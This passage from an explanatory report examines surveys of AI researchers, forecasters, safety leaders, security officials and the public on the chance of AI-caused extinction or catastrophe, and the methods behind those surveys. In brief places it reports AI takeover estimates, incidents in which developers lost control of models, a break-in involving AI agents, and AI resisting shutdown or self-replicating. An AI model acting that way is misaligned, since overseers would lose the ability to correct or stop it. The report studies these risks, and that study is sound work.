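and the median falls below 10. That is an extreme assumption, but Grace's median of 5 per cent in 2023 survived a similar test. It is therefore safer to say that the typical respondent gave at least 5 per cent than that the typical respondent gave 10.

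None of these checks can reveal what the silent majority thinks. If only 30 per cent of the people who did not reply in 2024 would have given at least 10 per cent, the share among everyone invited would be

0.10 × 51 + 0.90 × 30 ≈ 32 per cent.

Limited evidence suggests how people who didn't reply might have answered. In 2023, women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People with a first degree from Asia replied somewhat less often than average and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so including a proportionate share of them would have raised the overall estimates. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people to explain why they were not taking part. Only 12 did, and two of them objected to the possible effects of such research, such as drawing attention away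 from present problems. People with such objections may well give lower estimates, but 12 replies are too few to show how common they are.

Other gaps could affect the result in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the sample may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. These researchers might expect both greater benefits and greater dangers than their colleagues. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. Those researchers know the newest systems best, but they have more money at stake.

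### The people who pay for the survey

Some critics suspect that AI Impacts slants its surveys to please funders who are worried about extinction. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. Paying 2,000 people $50 each costs $100,000, and she argues it would be odd to spend that much on reducing bias only to add it elsewhere.

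This is a reasonable reply to an accusation of deliberate dishonesty. Researchers can also influence a survey unintentionally, through the subjects they choose to ask about. AI Impacts has ties to people who work on AI safety, and it has asked about extinction in every survey. But it has published its questions, so others can judge them. After peer review, the *Journal of AI Research* published the 2016 survey, which used almost the same questions.

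The organisers' names could also have attracted people who share their worries. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The logos did not consistently affect how many people replied. She notes that this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

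### What a guess is worth

AI researchers know how to build AI systems, but this does not make them good at predicting the future of civilisation. Grace largely accepts this. She calls their predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and notes that they differ so much that a typical prediction must be fairly inaccurate. She still gives two reasons for collecting them.

Grace gives two reasons why the surveys matter. The first is that they disprove a claim people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If true, that claim would give the public a good reason to relax. This argument works even if the researchers are poor forecasters, because it depends only on what they believe. The second reason is that governments have to guess anyway. A minister who decides whether to regulate AI or speed it up is betting on the size of its risks and benefits, and the guesses of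 thousands of informed people may be better than one minister's. This reason is weaker, since a minister could also rely on safety tests or detailed arguments, which a survey does not replace. Grace says that governments should often respond to such rough estimates by commissioning more careful work.

Another doubt is that someone who thinks catastrophe extremely unlikely might answer 5 per cent simply because it sounds small. Grace discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who were asked the ordinary question. If the same effect applied to the AI Impacts surveys, an answer of 5 per cent would become roughly 1 in 20 million.

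Grace doubts that it does. A person who wanted to express a tiny risk as a whole number would presumably choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also answered 10 or 50 per cent, which is hard to explain if they meant a tiny risk. And people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher estimates than those who had not, although they had had more time to notice if their numbers were far too large. These are good reasons to think most respondents meant a substantial risk. But Grace has not repeated the test on AI researchers. She also argues that the effect has appeared in only one study, which would be a stronger point if other people had looked for it. A future survey could test this by giving a random half of the sample the "1 in X" format.

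Language models give similar answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 models from 33 developers the general question five times each. But the models were trained on human writing, possibly including articles about these surveys, so their 10 per cent is not independent evidence.

### "Researchers say there's a 5% chance"

In January 2024 many journalists reported the third survey under headlines that Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes as variations on the theme that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headline writers were responsible for this particular exaggeration, although the magazine's title blames the survey.

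Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is a typical example. The headline presents the median of a very wide range of answers as a single estimate that researchers seem to share. It also leaves out disempowerment, and so attributes the whole 5 per cent to extinction. The article's first sentence adds that AI will "become uncontrollable", which is closer to the loss-of-control question, where the median answer was 10 per cent. The article quotes the researchers' warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", but only after stating the prediction as a finding.

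Careful reporting takes only a few more words. TIME's article *Katja Grace* reported that the researchers "expressed a wide range of views in response to almost every question". In 2026 Portfolio reported that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or loss of power at 10 per cent or more. This includes both outcomes and makes clear that the other half gave lower figures, though "half of those who answered" would be more accurate. Mistakes can also make the danger look smaller, as when a journalist reports only the 5 per cent median and leaves out the many researchers who gave 10 per cent or more.

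### How to read the median

Researchers disagree widely around the median of 10 per cent. In the 2024 survey, a quarter gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more, according to the commentator Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to trust. He is right about the size of the risk, but respondents do not generally regard the danger as negligible, and only a minority think disaster is more likely than not, since at most about a quarter can have given a probability above 50 per cent.

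The disagreement may also matter less for policy than it seems. A reader of Hanania's article commented that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for much the same response, because anyone would want to make either far smaller. This argument is persuasive for cheap precautions such as safety research, which most of the researchers support. It is less persuasive for stopping AI development altogether, because people would have to weigh the risk against the lives that better medicine might save, and their decision could depend on whether the risk is 2 or 17 per cent.

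Another reader noticed that some low estimates probably assume that governments will restrict AI in time. A politician who cited those estimates as a reason not to regulate AI would be misusing them.

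## Other expert panels, and where experts and the public differ

In AI Impacts' surveys, an expert is someone who has published at one of six research venues. Other organisations have questioned forecasters, leaders of AI safety groups, retired military officers and former officials. Their typical estimates of the chance of a disaster range from well under 1 per cent to 25 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought specialists in AI and other dangers together with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in predicting ordinary world events. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures working on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

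In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 international experts to rate 24 kinds of risk from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) summarises a survey of American national security professionals. Two news organisations surveyed smaller groups of researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the survey by the website Cybernews, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports the one by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

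| Who answered | When | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Same | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and related work | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Five years | More than 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
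| 111 national security professionals | April–July 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10 million people | By 2050 | 40% of them gave at least 5% |
| 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI catastrophe | This century | Over 40% of them gave at least 10% |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts (Svenska Dagbladet) | 2026 | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control, caused by AI | Before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some gave no estimate |

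### Forecasters and safety leaders

The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of the AI experts'. Saeri and colleagues mention only the AI experts' figure, describing it as the tournament's forecast of a roughly 3 per cent chance of extinction. Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle nine-tenths of the estimates from both groups ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

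It is unclear which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, which is limited evidence of how well they can forecast to 2100. The AI experts knew the subject better, but some had chosen to work on it because it worried them. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. However, the institute checked the predictions that had come due and found essentially no relationship between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk.

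The tournament also ended before ChatGPT appeared, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts and asks them mostly how capable and widely used AI will become. Their answers to those questions don't show whether they think AI is dangerous, because an expert can expect powerful AI soon without expecting it to cause harm.

The safety leaders' median of 25 per cent is the highest in the table, which is unsurprising given that they work on preventing disasters. All 59 gave at least 5 per cent, and nine gave 70 per cent or more. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the risk seriously. One critic guessed that the people invited represent only about 30 per cent of the thinking in the field.

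Their question also covered more than extinction from AI. It did not name AI as the cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

The difference between losing control and dying out can be large. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these figures give

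0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9 per cent

for extinction following a takeover in that period, though Greenblatt allows up to 300 years after the takeover for people to die out.

### A catastrophe that falls far short of extinction

The 272 experts gave much higher probabilities for a much shorter period, but Saeri and colleagues used a far lower threshold for catastrophe. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. AI could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone, by putting many people out of work.

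The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, they divided their probabilities among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, as the risk most likely to end in catastrophe. On average, they gave it a 21.5 per cent chance of causing one by late 2030. This category combines misuse, loss of control and accidents, so the figure does not show how much of the danger they expected from AI acting on its own.

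Readers may be tempted to combine the 18 risks that exceeded 10 per cent. If each had exactly a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent.

But the risks overlap a great deal. A race between companies could lead one of them to release a dangerous system, which someone could then use in a cyberattack. Three of the study's categories would then describe the same disaster. The experts' ratings imply only that their average estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe should be no lower than 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any single risk.

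All these estimates assume that companies and governments take no further measures against AI's risks. When the experts assumed practical precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent, but only five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is rough and that the harms at each level may not be equally bad. A permanent dictatorship, for example, might belong with 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. Small changes to the thresholds could also move a risk above or below 10 per cent. The percentages are means, not medians.

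### National security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a group that forecasters had found very hard to reach. The group included former under secretaries, retired senior officers and people still in government. Forty per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050. The other 60 per cent apparently gave a lower figure or none. Extinction would kill far more than 10 million people, so the typical respondent probably also put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 below 5 per cent.

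They were not relaxed about it, though. Sixty-one per cent thought the probability of a catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept in order to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least

61 − 40 = 21 per cent

considered the risk as high as they could tolerate, or higher, without putting it at 5 per cent or more. Asking only for a probability would have made these people look unconcerned.

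A third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. They could have been thinking of something close to the end of human rule, or of one program that spreads between computers and that nobody can delete. The misuse of AI by adversaries ranked first among threats to national security, with 72 per cent placing it in their top three.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the survey closed on 15 July. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure that the recent incidents in which developers lost control of their models would have affected the results. The Forecasting Research Institute was a partner, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey financially. That support is a reason to look closely at the questions, but an organisation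 that wanted only alarming results would be unlikely to have publicised that most respondents gave such a low probability.

Foreign policy experts may worry more about how governments handle AI than about the technology itself. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 of them about AI up to 2035, and over 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented. Only 5 per cent thought that regulators, courts and other domestic institutions would keep up with the technology.

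### What researchers worry about most

Researchers can also seem more or less worried about extinction depending on whether the survey asks for a probability or for their greatest fear. Ananya Karanam of University College London read thousands of AI researchers' written answers about what worried them. Only 3 per cent were most worried that out-of-control AI would threaten human existence. Malicious use (11 per cent), other misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent) were all more common worries. Karanam calls the results a corrective to media hype about existential risk.

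The 3 per cent figure does not conflict with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also reports that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Many of them may have feared much the same thing as the 3 per cent without calling it extinction.

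The survey had more respondents than AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but a response rate of only 4 per cent. AI Impacts also criticises it for apparently discarding a fifth of the completed questionnaires and for not reporting any attempt to measure bias from people who did not reply. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, so it has an interest in finding fault with this one, but its objections are reasonable. Another press report, probably about the same survey, says that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent favoured it (Tech Brew, 2025).

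In November 2026 Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The figures match the Cybernews survey of 1–9 October, in which 39.2 per cent wanted a slower pace and 15.7 per cent a temporary suspension. That makes 54.9 per cent, but only 103 people took part. Even if Cybernews had drawn them at random, the margin of error would be

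1.96 × √(0.549 × 0.451 / 103) ≈ 9.6 points,

so the true share could have been below half. "Stop" is also stronger than the temporary suspension that respondents chose.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* opens by saying that nearly two-thirds of these researchers thought it plausible that AI could become a major threat to humanity within five years. According to Playtech, they were judging the risk from a system able to improve itself. About 30 per cent thought it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk, and another 33 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. About a quarter thought AI could already improve itself, while others expected this to take decades, so they did not all have the same five-year period in mind.

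When asked about the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent of the researchers chose misuse by people, 28.2 per cent chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4 per cent chose AI pursuing goals its designers did not intend. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29 per cent expected it to be bad.

Svenska Dagbladet's survey is too small and varied to yield a useful average. The highest estimates, of 60 to 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors, all at Chalmers university in Gothenburg. Some respondents thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and others thought nobody knew enough to give a number. Surveys that require a percentage don't show this last view, because people who hold it must either invent a figure or drop out.

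### A tool or an agent

In his survey of 111 people who work in AI, Field looked for the beliefs behind these differences. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that developers could simply turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

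The table shows average agreement with five of his statements before the respondents read anything, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
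| Advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differed far more over whether people could switch an AI off than over whether it would develop a drive to preserve itself. Many academics and engineers apparently accept that an advanced system might resist being shut down, but are less sure that it would succeed. If so, more evidence that AI models resist shutdown may do little to change their minds, and evidence that people had tried and failed to stop one would matter more.

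The table's figures for safety researchers come from very few people. They made up 9.3 per cent of respondents, or about ten people, and every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7 rounded), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field was affiliated with.

The two views are also less separate than their names suggest. Seventy-seven per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least

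77 + 43 − 100 = 20 per cent

therefore agreed with both. There is nothing illogical about this, since a person can think a risk exaggerated but still serious. Field found that certain beliefs are correlated, which does not mean that every expert belongs to one camp or the other.

He also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field writes in his summary that just 21 per cent had heard of it, but that cannot be right, because his own figures imply that at least 37 per cent knew something about it. A third of respondents knew little or nothing about even the alignment problem, the general difficulty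 of making AI do what people intend.

The least worried people knew these ideas least well, so Field recommends that safety researchers begin by explaining the basics. But their lack of worry may explain why they knew less, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Those most concerned about AI knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, and a sceptic could say that they worry because they understand real systems less well. Field's experiment with short readings was too small to show whether learning the arguments changes experts' minds.

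### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its participants far more time. In the 2022 tournament, they made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and read other teams' arguments, and they could revise their answers throughout. The institute paid prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasons. After months, the AI experts' median forecast was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

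In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. Eleven, mostly specialists, were concerned about AI, and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and explaining each other's positions. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

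Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 somebody would build AI able to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Both also thought AI could turn out very badly for humanity over the next thousand years, with the sceptics putting the chance at about 30 per cent and the concerned at about 40 per cent. The sceptics mainly doubted that such a disaster could come soon. They expected slow change, with time for people to notice problems and respond, while the concerned thought a very capable system could overwhelm those responses.

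The institute also looked for an event before 2030 that would bring the groups' views closer together. The best candidate was an independent test showing that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' own forecasts implied that even this would close only about a twentieth of the gap. The Hugging Face break-in resembled such an event in some ways, but OpenAI contained its agents, so each group could cite it as support for its view.

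Knowing the arguments better therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce agreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. Experts sometimes misunderstand one another because they define advanced AI differently, but even people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, disagree widely about when it will arrive and how risky it is. Their disputes include whether present methods can produce general AI, how quickly businesses will adopt it and how suddenly its abilities might grow.

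Differences in when people expect powerful AI also explain little of the disagreement about risk among those who are already worried. At the 2026 summit, those who expected it sooner tended to see a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Squaring that figure shows that differences in expected dates were associated with about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates.

### The same questions for experts and the public

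The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) provides the clearest comparison of experts and the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from its randomly recruited panel and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found among speakers and authors at AI conferences.

| Answer | Public (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
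| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11 | 47 |
| More concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24 | 76 |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 23 | 73 |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56 | 25 |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
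| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58 | 56 |

Experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI's benefits and its effect on work, but they were no less worried about inaccurate information or bias, and just as likely to fear weak regulation. Experts seem to lose some worries and keep others, so the gap can't be explained by saying that people who understand AI stop worrying about it.

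AI experts also differ from the public in ways other than knowledge. They chose to work on AI, often earn good money from it, and are mostly men. Among Pew's experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent instead of 56, still about three times the public's 17 per cent. Gender explains little of the gap, but we cannot use Pew's figures to separate the effect of knowing more about AI from that of having a career in it.

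Brauner and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave their 71 scenarios to 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. On the whole, experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The groups largely agreed about AI that makes medical diagnoses and about criminals who use AI, but were further apart on AI that decides court cases or makes political decisions.

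The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging a scenario's overall value. If everyone rated a scenario's benefit at 60 and its risk at 40, a person who weighed them equally would value it at 20 (60 − 40), while one who gave risk half weight would value it at 40 (60 − 20). Experts and the public could therefore agree on a technology's benefits and risks and still disagree about whether to welcome it. Teaching the public more about AI would not remove that disagreement, because it comes from how much danger people will accept.

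### Are experts calmer about extinction?

Neither comparison answers this. Pew's questions were about the country, daily life, work and familiar harms. One of the German scenarios was that AI considers humans a threat, which is closer, but a machine could see people as a threat without being able to kill them. Each participant also rated only 15 scenarios, so about

119 × 15 / 71 ≈ 25 experts

judged any single one. That is enough to find a pattern across all the scenarios, but too few to say much about this one.

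Experts' optimism about AI's effect on daily life is poor evidence that they dismiss the risk of extinction. Many of the optimists in AI Impacts' 2023 survey still saw a real chance of an extremely bad outcome. A politician who says experts are relaxed about AI may correctly describe their views on medicine and work but misstate how likely they think such an outcome is.

It would be just as misleading to compare the researchers' median of 10 per cent with the 33 per cent of Americans who told ABC that the risk of extinction was high, because the first figure is a probability and the second is a share of people. Even answers to the same question might not be comparable if the two groups had to give them in different formats.

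Even researchers sometimes confuse probabilities with shares of people. Brauner and colleagues cite an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom as showing that a third of AI experts considered the arrival of superintelligence bad or extremely bad. The experts had actually put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

In other fields, experts are not always calmer than the public. Brauner and colleagues note that laypeople saw more risk in nanotechnology than specialists did, but that health experts take the dangers of smoking and obesity more seriously than the public does. Experts and the public often agree about hurricanes, particularly in high-risk areas. Residents there may have been through a hurricane, whereas nobody has experienced superintelligence.
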